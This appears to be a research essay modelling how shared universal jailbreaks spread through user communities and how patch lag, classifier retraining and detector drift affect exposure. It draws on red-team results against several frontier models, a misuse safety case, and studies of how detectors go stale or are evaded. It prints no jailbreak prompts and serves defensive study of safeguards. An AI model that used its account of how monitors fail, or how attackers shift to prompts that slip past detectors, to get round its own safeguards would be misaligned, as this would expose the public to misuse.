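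Finally, sharing adds little risk when nearly everyone who wants a jailbreak can find one alone. If p were 0.9, the independent model would give 9,000 exposed users out of 10,000, and sharing would raise this only to 9,500.

In an intermediate case, most users cannot find a jailbreak but somebody always does. If p is 0.01, about 100 of the 10,000 users find one, and the expected number of exposed users is 5,050. The independent model gives the wrong average if the developer uses p alone. But the correlation between users is practically zero because there is always a jailbreak to share, so the model gives the right spread if the developer instead uses each user's full probability of exposure, about 50%.

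The independent model is least suitable for jailbreaks that are universal, easy to copy and hard to find.

### How hard universal jailbreaks are to find

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported about 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's newest classifier system. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No jailbreak got answers to all eight in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One got answers to more than five, after 30 hours of work. The paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, so this one arguably counts.

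If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,736 hours is statistically compatible with a rate as high as one per 580 hours. A hundred thousand users who each spent a minute trying would put in almost as many hours as the testers did, although most of the users would be much less skilled.

The comparison with older systems is also uncertain. In 695,000 attempts, testers of the previous generation found 13 jailbreaks that got answers to more than five questions. If the new system were no better, a test of 198,000 attempts would find at most one such jailbreak about 12% of the time. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that had survived the program, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

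Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that finding it took six hours of expert work and that it succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking whether the final version stopped the attack.

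Jailbreaking did not necessarily become easier between January and April, because the two tests involved different companies, subjects and testers. Most of Anthropic's testers were taking part in a bounty program, while the institute's team finds jailbreaks professionally.

The results for Claude Fable 5 suggest that finding a jailbreak depends heavily on who is testing. According to the security news site SC Media, participants in a public bounty program made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. But CNAS cites Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The bounty hunters and the institute may have tested different versions of the safeguards. Even so, an average across all testers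 would be a poor guide to how soon the best of them will succeed.

Later results are also mixed. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article, reports that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organizations found no jailbreak that met its criteria. The testers had more information than an ordinary user, including which part of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

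OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says it has since addressed them. Those searches could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outside attackers cannot see. One part of the work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the tested model alone.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. Davies said in December 2025 that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found that attacks on the best-protected models had become longer and more sophisticated only for certain kinds of request.

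In one of these comparisons, jailbreak time rose from ten minutes for the earlier model to seven hours for the later one. Davies's team broke the earlier model with a public attack they already knew, so the ten minutes measure how long it took to copy a jailbreak rather than discover one. A developer that used this figure to estimate p would be counting sharing as discovery.

None of these tests measures p directly, because p also depends on how many users have the necessary skill and how long they keep trying. As a rough illustration, suppose one user in 100,000 has an expert's skill and searches for as long as an expert needs on average. If finds come at a constant rate, that user has a 63% chance of success, so p is about 0.000006.

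With that value of p, a forum of 10,000 users would produce an average of 0.06 finds a month, which is well within the range where exposure grows with the square of the community's size. A service with 100 million users would produce about 630, so somebody on it would almost certainly have a universal jailbreak, even though most individual forums would have no finder of their own. In a forum without a finder, a single member who also reads another forum could matter more than the skill of all the other members.

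### What happens when jailbreaks become harder to find

Better safeguards reduce p. The table shows the effect in the community of 10,000 users, with s still at 0.5.

| Discovery probability, p | Exposed users, independent model | Exposed users, with sharing | Share of exposure due to sharing | Chance that anyone finds a jailbreak | Correlation between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 5,500 | 82% | over 99.99% | 0.00 |
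| 0.001 | 10 | 5,005 | 99.8% | over 99.99% | 0.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 3,161 | 99.97% | 63% | 0.27 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 476 | 99.98% | 9.5% | 0.48 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 50 | 99.98% | 1.0% | 0.50 |

As discovery becomes rarer, a larger share of the remaining exposure comes from sharing. The average number of users who receive a jailbreak for each one who finds it is (1 − p) × s × (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)) / p. This number rises toward s × (n − 1) as p falls, which is about 5,000 in this community.

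Early improvements to the safeguards can do little to reduce exposure. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, exposure falls by 99% in the independent model but by only 9% with sharing, because the community still has about ten finders and one is enough to spread the jailbreak. Once the expected number of finders is well below one, exposure falls almost in proportion to p.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the failure rate fell by almost four-fifths. These figures do not translate directly into p. But if p also fell to a fifth of its previous value, the benefit would depend heavily on its starting value. Exposure in the example community would fall by about 14% if p started at 0.001, and by 79% if it started at 0.00001.

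Rarer discovery also makes the remaining incidents more sudden. At p = 0.000001, a find happens about once in a hundred months, but it still exposes about 5,000 people. Reducing p makes such incidents less frequent but no smaller. The developer can make them smaller by reducing s, for example by patching the jailbreak before most members see it. When finds are rare, halving p and halving s have almost the same effect on the average, so the developer would need to compare the effort each takes. When finds are common, halving s is much more effective.

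### Jailbreaks that work on several models

So far, we have considered each community separately, but a jailbreak that works on several models can link communities that use different ones. Suppose two communities of 10,000 users each use a different model, with the same p and s as in the original example. If jailbreaks for one model never work on the other, the two communities have an average of about 952 exposed users in total, and the chance that both have an outbreak in the same month is 0.9%.

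If every jailbreak works on both models, and members pass them to the other community as readily as to their own, the two communities behave like one community of 20,000. The average rises to about 1,813. The chance of an outbreak each month is now 18%, and each outbreak exposes about 10,000 people across both models. Real pairs of communities probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks carry over between models from the same company. OpenAI tested a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on several of its models without their production safeguards. On high-risk biology requests, GPT-5.5 refused only 11.5% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, so at least 83% of the prompts must have worked on both. This overstates how often an ordinary jailbreak would carry over, because OpenAI generated the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models. GPT-6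 Astra, which had new training against such attacks, refused 97.3% of them.

Production safeguards can make a jailbreak that works on one model more or less likely to work on another. OpenAI uses the same two-stage monitoring design for all three GPT-5.6 models, so a method that gets past the monitor on one may well work on the others. But it trains the classifiers that read a model's internal activations separately for each model, because the activation patterns differ. An attack that gets past one of these classifiers may therefore fail against another.

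OpenAI's results do not show how often jailbreaks carry over between companies. CNAS recommends that US agencies reproduce each newly reported jailbreak and variants of it, and test them on models from across the industry. These tests would help a developer estimate how much of its risk comes from people trying to jailbreak other companies' models.

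## The race between spread and repair

A patch comes too late if most of the people who would use a shared jailbreak have already done so. The number of uses a patch prevents depends on how fast the jailbreak spreads and on the patch lag, L, which is the time from when the developer first detects the jailbreak to when it stops working. The formulas below are simple derivations, and the numbers in them are invented unless a source is cited.

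### Uses before the patch

Suppose the developer detects each use of a jailbreak with probability d. The first detection then comes, on average, at use number 1/d. If d is 0.01, people use the jailbreak about 100 times before the developer knows it exists.

If people use the jailbreak at a constant rate of c times a day, the lag adds cL uses. The average total before the patch is

1/d + cL.

If the total number of uses grows exponentially at a rate r, the lag multiplies the total, and the average is

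e^(rL) / d.

Let c be 100, and let the growing total double every day. A one-day lag gives 200 uses in both cases. A seven-day lag gives 800 uses at the constant rate and 12,800 with growth. An eighth day would add 100 uses at the constant rate and 12,800 with growth.

At the moment of detection, people are using the growing jailbreak about 69 times a day and the other one 100 times a day. A developer that ranked jailbreaks by current use would patch the other one first, when it should start with the growing one.

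Growth also makes early detection more valuable. Raising d from 0.01 to 0.02 prevents 50 uses in the constant case, however long the lag is. In the growing case it halves the total number of uses, as much as shortening the lag by one doubling time would.

An unlucky delay in detection also leads to more uses when use is growing. There is a 5% chance that the developer detects none of the first 298 uses. With a seven-day lag, the total would then be about 1,000 uses at the constant rate and 38,000 with growth.

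These formulas treat each use as an independent chance of detection. But a classifier that misses a jailbreak once will probably miss it again, because the later uses look much like the first. The developer may then learn of the jailbreak only when somebody reports it, after far more than 100 uses.

Exponential growth slows down once a jailbreak has reached much of a community. If each of n users would use it once, and k of them have done so when the developer detects it, a standard logistic curve gives a total of

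k × e^(rL) / (1 + (k/n) × (e^(rL) − 1)).

With 10,000 users and detection at the 100th use, a seven-day lag gives about 5,600 uses instead of 12,800. A 14-day lag gives about 9,900, so a patch that late prevents almost no first uses. In a community of a million users, a seven-day lag still gives about 12,600 uses. Computer worms have followed curves of this shape. According to *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*, the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected 75,000 machines in under half an hour before it leveled off.

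*Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* uses this kind of model to calculate a deadline for repairs. A worm needs roughly ln(N)/β hours to reach a large share of N vulnerable computers, where β is the number of new infections per infected computer per hour. For the Code Red worm, with about 360,000 vulnerable computers and a β of 1.8, this is about seven hours, and a patching scheme that takes longer is practically useless.

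By the same formula, a jailbreak whose users double daily takes about 13 days to spread from one finder to 10,000 users and 20 days to reach a million. A community a hundred times as large therefore gives the developer only one extra week. In either community, almost seven days have passed by the 100th use.

### How long repairs take

Developers publish little about how long they take to patch jailbreaks. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 took 18 days from the government's order to the announcement of the new classifier. Nobody could use the technique during that time because Anthropic had suspended access to the model. If use had instead doubled daily with no limit on growth, 100 uses would have become 26 million. Suspension stops the spread immediately, however long the repair takes, but it also cuts off every legitimate user.

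OpenAI kept its service running in a less serious case. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) summarizes a BBC report about a prompt that many people had shared for innocent fun. The security company Mindgard found that a slightly altered version produced gory and sexualized images, reported this to OpenAI in May 2026, and received an automated reply. Users could easily get around OpenAI's first fix, and the company added more safeguards only after the BBC contacted it in June. Small changes to the prompt still worked even then, so the lag for this family of prompts was at least two weeks and had not clearly ended.

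Some reports may never lead to a repair. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers set their own timelines for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding. They want an independent organization to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks in each model. Without such figures, an outsider cannot reliably estimate L.

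In ordinary software, most of the delay comes after someone has written the patch, because people take so long to install it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) estimates that the share of systems an attacker can exploit through a given vulnerability peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly would therefore make relatively little difference. The developer of a hosted AI model can install a patch for everyone at once, so almost all of the delay comes from understanding the jailbreak, building the repair and testing it. Speeding up any of these steps has a direct benefit.

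A developer can also reduce a jailbreak's use before the full repair is ready. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it confirms their severity. Its draft severity scale lets staff raise a jailbreak's rating if the weakness will take a long time to patch. The growth formula supports this rule, since a long lag and a fast spread multiply each other's effects.

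### Two communities that keep a jailbreak going

A jailbreak that would die out in each of two communities on its own can keep spreading if their members exchange prompts. The table illustrates this with a private chat server and a public forum, giving the average number of new users to whom one exposed user passes the jailbreak.

| | From one private user | From one public user |
|---|---|---|
| New private users | 0.6 | 0.2 |
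| New public users | 2.0 | 0.5 |

On its own, the private community has a reproduction number of 0.6, and a finder there leads to an average of 1.5 further exposed users before the spread stops. The public community's own reproduction number is 0.5, and a finder there leads to an average of one further exposed user.

When the two groups are connected, each private user passes the jailbreak to 2.0 public users, who spread it to another 2.0 on the forum. Those four public users pass it back to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 private users. The first private user also passes it directly to 0.6 others, so each private user leads to 1.4 new private users on average, and the jailbreak keeps spreading.

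The combined R is the factor by which exposure grows in each round of sharing, once the mix of private and public users has settled. Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the table:

R = [0.6 + 0.5 + √((0.6 − 0.5)² + 4 × 2.0 × 0.2)] / 2 ≈ 1.18.

Halving the flow from private to public users, from 2.0 to 1.0, lowers R to exactly 1.0, so each round is about as large as the one before. Over the first ten rounds, a jailbreak found by a private user would expose about 17 more users on average, instead of 60. Any further reduction in the flow would make the spread die out.

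Halving the flow in the other direction, from 0.2 to 0.1, has the same effect on R, because the two flows enter the formula only as a product. Halving the sharing within the private community reduces R only to 1.04, and halving it within the public community reduces R only to 1.08. A faster patch would reduce all four numbers in the table, since every exposed user would have less time to pass the jailbreak on. Reducing each number by 16% would again bring R to 1.0.

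R does not account for how long each round of sharing takes. If a round takes a day, an R of 1.18 means that exposure doubles about every four days. If a round takes a month, exposure doubles about every four months, and even a slow developer can keep up.

A jailbreak can still die out when each user passes it to more than one person on average. If the number of people each user passes it to follows a Poisson distribution, a private finder has about a 41% chance of starting a spread that keeps growing, and a public finder has a 14% chance. In *SIR-Hawkes*, Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues (2017) fitted an epidemic-style model to chains of retweets and found a similar division. The predicted chain sizes had two peaks, a larger one for chains that ended almost immediately and a smaller one for chains that grew large. Early on, nobody could tell which kind a chain would be. A developer would face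 the same problem with a jailbreak that has only a handful of users.

Links between groups have helped predict the spread of things other than jailbreaks. In *Predictive Analysis for Social Diffusion*, Colbaugh and Glass (2009) studied the growth of the Swedish Social Democratic Party from 1889 to 1918, when traveling activists connected distant districts. Among the connected districts, average membership across the network predicted a district's membership the next year better than the district's own current membership did.

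Colbaugh and Glass also looked at nine events that might have set off protests among Muslims, including a Danish newspaper's publication of cartoons of Muhammad. Four led to large protests. The early spread of discussion across separate blog communities identified these four better than chance, while the total number of posts did not. Nine events is a very small sample, and protests differ from jailbreak prompts in many ways. Still, a jailbreak that appears in several unconnected groups within days may deserve more attention than one with many posts in a single group.

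### Broadcasts and limited attention

The objection to this is that information does not spread like a virus. Lerman (2016) reviewed studies of Twitter and the news site Digg in *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* and found that very few items spread widely. Most chains of sharing are small and stop within one step of the source.

Digg users voted for news stories, and their followers could see the votes. In *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011) traced how votes for 3,553 stories spread from follower to follower in June 2009. Users voted for a story 1.3% of the time when one person they followed had voted for it. In a standard epidemic model of Digg's network, a story can spread to a large part of the network if this rate is above about 0.6%. Yet most stories spread from their submitters to fewer than 0.1% of active users,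 and only the news of Michael Jackson's death reached about 5%.

The epidemic model failed mainly because it treated every exposure as a fresh chance of infection. It gave a user who followed ten people who had voted for a story a 12% chance of voting too, about ten times the real figure. This error mattered a great deal because most users who saw a story had seen votes from more than one person they followed. When the researchers gave simulated users only one chance to respond, the outbreaks became about ten times smaller and matched the real ones.

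Lerman attributes this to people's limited attention. In one experiment, participants recommended items from a list of 100, and items in the top few positions received three to five times as many recommendations as items far down the list. On social media, new posts push older ones down the feed, so people soon stop seeing the older ones. This happens fastest for users who follow many accounts, so these well-connected users are less likely to pass on any particular post.

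Large audiences usually come from broadcasts, in which many people get an item directly from one source. Researchers measure this with "structural virality", the average number of steps between any two people in a chain of sharing. If everyone shares directly from the original post, the figure is just under 2, however large the audience. In *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023), which covers the Irish abortion referendum, the median was 1.33, the value for a chain of three people. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports data from the Chinese platform Weibo, where the median was around 2 for chains of up to 3,000 people and broadcasting dominated the largest chains.

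A broadcast changes which hours of delay matter to a developer. Suppose a popular post will eventually lead to 5,000 uses, half of the remaining uses happen each day, and the developer again detects the jailbreak after an average of 100 uses.

| Patch lag | Uses at a constant rate | Uses with daily doubling | Uses after one broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 125 | 119 | 880 |
| 1 day | 200 | 200 | 2,550 |
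| 3 days | 400 | 800 | 4,388 |
| 7 days | 800 | 12,800 | 4,962 |

After a broadcast, the first day of lag allows almost 2,500 uses and the seventh allows fewer than 100. With steady doubling, the seventh day allows the most. A developer that sees a jailbreak at the top of a popular site therefore needs a working fix within hours, even a crude one. If the developer cannot respond for a week, a few more days of work on a better patch will allow few additional uses, unless users repost the jailbreak or keep coming back to it.

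Each day of delay therefore multiplies the total only while person-to-person copying continues. The threshold at R = 1 is also less reliable than it appears in the two-community example. If members of the chat server keep posting to the same forum, later posts reach many of the same readers, and the spread slows well before everyone has the jailbreak. Even an R below 1 is not reassuring when a single post can reach thousands of people.

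The previous section's results hold up better, because they depend on how many people receive a jailbreak, not how many steps it takes to reach them. A broadcast makes exposure just as clustered as a long chain would. The Digg results also support that section's simplifying assumption that the probability of sharing is the same whether one person or fifty had found a jailbreak. However, Lerman notes that averages over different kinds of user can be misleading. When researchers grouped Twitter users by how many accounts they followed, repeated exposure did increase sharing in each group.

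Links between communities also still matter, though they work differently. The figure of 2.0 public users per private user could mean that each private user tells two people, or that one in a thousand posts the jailbreak on a forum where 2,000 people copy it. R is the same in both cases. In the second, most jailbreaks never leave the private server, and halving the flow would halve the frequency of large leaks but not their size.

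The Digg and Twitter studies may also be poor guides to how many people would use a jailbreak. They counted people who voted for an item or shared it, so someone who copied a prompt and told nobody would not appear in such data. People who want a jailbreak will also search for one, unlike most readers of a news feed, who read what it shows them. A jailbreak could therefore have many more users than sharers.

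### The uplift model in the safety case

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues concerns harms that take weeks or months of work, so the developer is racing against both the spread of the jailbreak and the people trying to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as one in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

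Their "uplift model" estimates how much an AI assistant adds to the expected damage. Experts estimate the following:

- a, the expected number of attempts a year, and D, the damage from each success.
- f(t), the distribution of how much time people are willing to invest.
- p_none(t) and p_pre(t), the chance of success after an investment of time t, with no AI assistant and with an unprotected one.
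- Q, the number of harmful requests a person makes per unit of time when nothing blocks them.

The red team's results supply E(r), the time a person needs to get around the safeguards for r requests. The risk with a protected assistant is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt,

where the success curve p_post satisfies

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In the second equation, safeguards delay people without otherwise changing what they achieve. If someone would have a 10% chance of success after 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add 45 days of work, the chance reaches 10% after 75 days. Some people give up before then. The uplift is R_post − R_none, where R_none is the risk with no AI assistant.

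For example, suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and each has no chance of success before a certain day and a 10% chance if they persist to that day or beyond. Suppose that day is day 90 without AI, day 75 with a protected assistant and day 30 with an unprotected one. If 5% of people persist for 90 days, 8% for 75 and 37% for 30, the expected numbers of successes a year are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.37. Compared with no AI, the protected assistant adds 0.03 expected successes a year and the unprotected one adds 0.32.

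The paper's equation for R_none appears to contain a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for an unprotected assistant, instead of p_none, which the paper defines but does not use in any other equation. In the example, the printed version would give an uplift of 0.08 − 0.37 = −0.29, as if releasing the assistant prevented harm. The paper's text describes the correct calculation, so the error does not affect the argument.

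Sharing a universal jailbreak affects the model through E(r). Finding one may take weeks, but copying it takes almost no time, and the uplift in the example rises about tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.32. Sharing also lowers the cost per person. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000, while one for Grok 4.5 cost only $24 in the weakest subject area. If 5,000 people shared a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, the cost would be less than $3 each.

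FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak is looser than the safety case's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one area of misuse. Some jailbreaks that meet this standard might therefore leave a novice with more work than the safety case assumes.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say developers can set all of them conservatively. One assumption is that attempts are independent. An error there has little effect on the expected harm as long as each attempt's chance of success is estimated correctly. But that chance depends on E(r), and a shared jailbreak changes E(r) for everyone at once. The developer's estimate is then wrong for every attempt until the red team learns of the jailbreak. This is why the safety case has the red team keep searching throughout deployment.

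### When a universal jailbreak gets out

Clymer and colleagues use the release simulation from the previous section to check whether a developer would have time to respond. Attempts begin at random times, and from the day the universal jailbreak appears, every attempt progresses as fast as it would with an unprotected assistant. The safety case allows one month for a response, a figure the paper calls arbitrary. Since the risk takes three months to pass the limit, the developer seems to have plenty of time. If it cannot repair the safeguards within the month, it can restrict access.

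The simulation assumes that the jailbreak reaches everyone on the first day, which is a pessimistic estimate of how fast it spreads. The assumption that the release doesn't change the number or timing of attempts is more optimistic. How wrong would this second assumption have to be before a month was too long?

The safety case assumes no attempt can succeed in less than 14 days. People who start because of the jailbreak therefore add no successes during that time, and a developer that patches within it prevents nearly all the harm they would do. As a rough test, suppose the rate of harm from new attempts then rises in a straight line and reaches the limit on day 90. If the release multiplies the number of new attempts by m, the rate instead reaches the limit on day 14 + 76/m.

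| New attempts after the release | Day on which risk reaches the limit | Days left to notice the jailbreak, if the response takes 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | 60 |
| Twice as many | 52 | 22 |
| Three times as many | 39 | 9 |
| Five times as many | 29 | None |

The one-month response is too slow once attempts increase almost fivefold, even if the developer notices the jailbreak on the day it appears. This calculation leaves out attempts already under way and the risk that existed before the release, so it shows only how sensitive the three-month figure could be.

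The last column matters because the month begins when the developer identifies the danger, not when the jailbreak appears. One family of jailbreaks spent 109 days on Discord before it reached websites, so a developer that watched only websites in 2023 would have missed it for longer than the 60 days available even with no increase in attempts.

Nobody seems to have measured how a jailbreak's release affects the number of people who attempt serious misuse, but software attacks offer a comparison. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from 11 million computers to study 18 software vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. These attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 targeted fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

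That number is far too high to use for m. It measures attacks and malicious files, and one person can produce thousands of those automatically. An attempt in the safety case takes a person weeks, and very few people want to cause harm on that scale. But a fivefold increase would be enough to use up the developer's time, and the software data show that disclosure can attract many attackers who previously lacked the technique.

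In the Tensor Trust game, by contrast, receiving a successful attack did not draw new players into attacking. If people planning serious harm behave similarly, a release would help those who were already trying and attract few others. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case, says that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will increase during a deployment. Most of these people probably don't plan to cause large-scale harm, so this does not directly contradict the assumption. A cautious developer could still run the simulation with two, five and ten times as many attempts after the release, and set its response time based on the results.

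The simulation may also overstate the risk. Its published pseudo-code appears to double-count the progress people made before the release. Suppose someone has a 4% chance of success when the jailbreak appears, and another month of unrestricted help would raise it to 10%. The code as printed adds the two figures and returns 14%. If the published chart came from the same code, a corrected version would take longer than three months to reach the limit.

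A patch does not undo help that people have already received. Someone who got most of the answers they needed before the patch can continue their work afterward, so harm may keep rising for a while. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. For those threats, the developer would need a temporary restriction ready before the jailbreak appears.

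## What a patch covers and how long it lasts

A patch usually blocks the jailbreak prompts the developer has seen and most of their close copies, but fewer of the variants that differ more, so it rarely stops a whole jailbreak family. Users then edit the old prompts or find new ones, so a patch that worked well in its first week may be much less effective a few months later.

### From report to release

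One of the most detailed accounts of routine patching is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that supplies a safety classifier to other businesses. The paper describes the largely automated system that has produced most of the classifier's updates since April 2026.

The process starts with Sangfor's staff collecting new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Software also searches live traffic for harmful subjects that the classifier wasn't trained on. The software measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples, keeps those that differ most and groups them by subject. A person reviews a group once it has at least 30 conversations.

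Staff write a description of each new jailbreak technique and supply at least 30 examples. If they had to take all 30 from live traffic and detected only one use in 100, people would have used the jailbreak about 3,000 times before they had enough examples. Outside researchers could supply examples sooner, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these researchers often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer.

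Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. They apply the new technique to ten categories of harm, so that the classifier doesn't associate it with only one. They also apply it to harmless requests, so that the classifier doesn't block a prompt for its style alone. When the threat is a new subject, such as help with illegal gambling, all the harmless examples concern the same subject. Some might discourage gambling, for instance. Without these harmless examples, the classifier could learn to block every mention of gambling.

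Next, software checks the labels and runs the current classifier on the new examples. A classifier facing an unfamiliar threat tends to either block nearly everything or let nearly everything through. The system gives more weight to the examples the classifier gets wrong, then retrains the classifier and tests it. If the new version still falls short, the system generates more examples and tries again.

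Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours to handle each threat, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Sangfor's team had previously managed three or four a month, so its output roughly doubled. The reported hours seem to start when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out the time it takes to notice one. Sangfor's classifier is also small, with 1.7 billion parameters. Even with these limits, the result makes the daily classifier updates that Clymer and colleagues assume look achievable.

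A good classifier can still fail after release if the software around it has a fault. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that infrastructure bugs found during development and testing could create effective jailbreaks, and it recommends testing the complete system. Automated patching also gives attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies how they could corrupt the training examples so that the retrained classifier blocks more harmless requests or misses more jailbreaks.

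### Known prompts and unfamiliar variants

In 2024, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much a patch can learn from a single example. They chose six jailbreak techniques and made an altered version of each to represent the changes that users make after a patch. They used one set of 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the patch, and two other sets to test the original and altered techniques. They tested three models, including GPT-4o, each with a small classifier that checked users' prompts.

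They compared five ways of patching:

- A language model writes text-matching rules that block prompts containing certain patterns.
- The developer retrains the input classifier on known jailbreaks and imitations of them.
- A simpler statistical classifier learns from numerical summaries of the same prompts.
- The input classifier sees the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it judges a prompt.
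- The system adds a reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's prompt.

Retraining the input classifier worked best. Trained on one example of each technique, the classifier cut the success rate of the original techniques by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The text-matching rules also worked well against the originals but lost much more of their effect against the altered versions.

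Most of the classifier's improvement depended on the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained it on repeated copies of the original examples, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets. With 1,000 imitations of each technique, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, although some imitations failed to reproduce the technique at all.

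All five methods made the system refuse more ordinary requests, and retraining the classifier caused the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues warn that the classifier may have done well partly because they trained and tested it on harmless chats from the same collection. A developer whose users ask for different things could see more false positives.

The altered versions were also fixed in advance, while real users can see which prompts fail and try again. Suppose, for illustration, that each new variant has a 3% chance of getting past a patch. One user who tries ten variants has a 26% chance of finding one that works. If 100 members of a chat server each try a different one, there is a 95% chance that at least one member succeeds and can share the working prompt with the others. The true figures would be lower because real variants resemble each other, so their chances of success are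 not independent. But a patch that would stop most individuals may still fail against a community that shares its results.

### How a detector goes out of date

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak detector loses accuracy. They needed a daily record of the jailbreaks people used in 2023. None was public, so they simulated one from 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, which showed how the votes for 76 suitable prompts had changed.

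For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts at random. Each draw was equally likely to favor popular prompts, as a novice would, or rising ones, as an experienced user would. This gave about 3,000 jailbreaks. They added 900 from forums, attached a harmful question to each prompt that lacked one, and mixed in 19,650 harmless chats from the same period.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, averaging about 4% over the whole period at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless chats. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, the average fell to 0.3%.

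This retraining could be worse than none when it used less data. In one test, the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a setting that flagged 1% of harmless chats, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 2.0% without. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about was also slightly worse than not retraining.

Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to find new kinds of jailbreak. It checks only conversations where the model gave a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful question from the rest of the prompt and replaces it with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt as containing a universal jailbreak.

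On the main data, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the regularly retrained detector. But on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak absent from that data, it found 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, while the retrained detector found 10% and 14%, respectively. Active monitoring can't prevent the first harmful answer because it has to wait for one, but a developer could use it to find examples for the next patch. It would miss narrow jailbreaks, since these don't work with other questions.

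The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% probably understates how fast a detector would lose accuracy today. The data end in December 2023 and leave out long conversations and narrow jailbreaks. Each of the 76 prompts also appears about 39 times on average in the simulated stream, so a detector has many chances to learn it.

More importantly, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector. The people who wrote these prompts were trying to beat ChatGPT's safeguards, and the votes reflect how well they succeeded. On a service that used the detector, users would switch to the prompts it missed. If 5.5% of the prompts in circulation got through and most users moved to those, far more than 5.5% of attempts would succeed.

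### Two repairs in use

OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 shows how a patch fared against jailbreak prompts that people had actually shared. The researchers who collected that year's jailbreaks from forums and websites tried 55 of them, five from each of the 11 larger families, on three versions of the model. They also tried 129 prompts from smaller families. The table shows how often the model answered questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited.

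| Version of GPT-3.5 | Larger families, average | Larger families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

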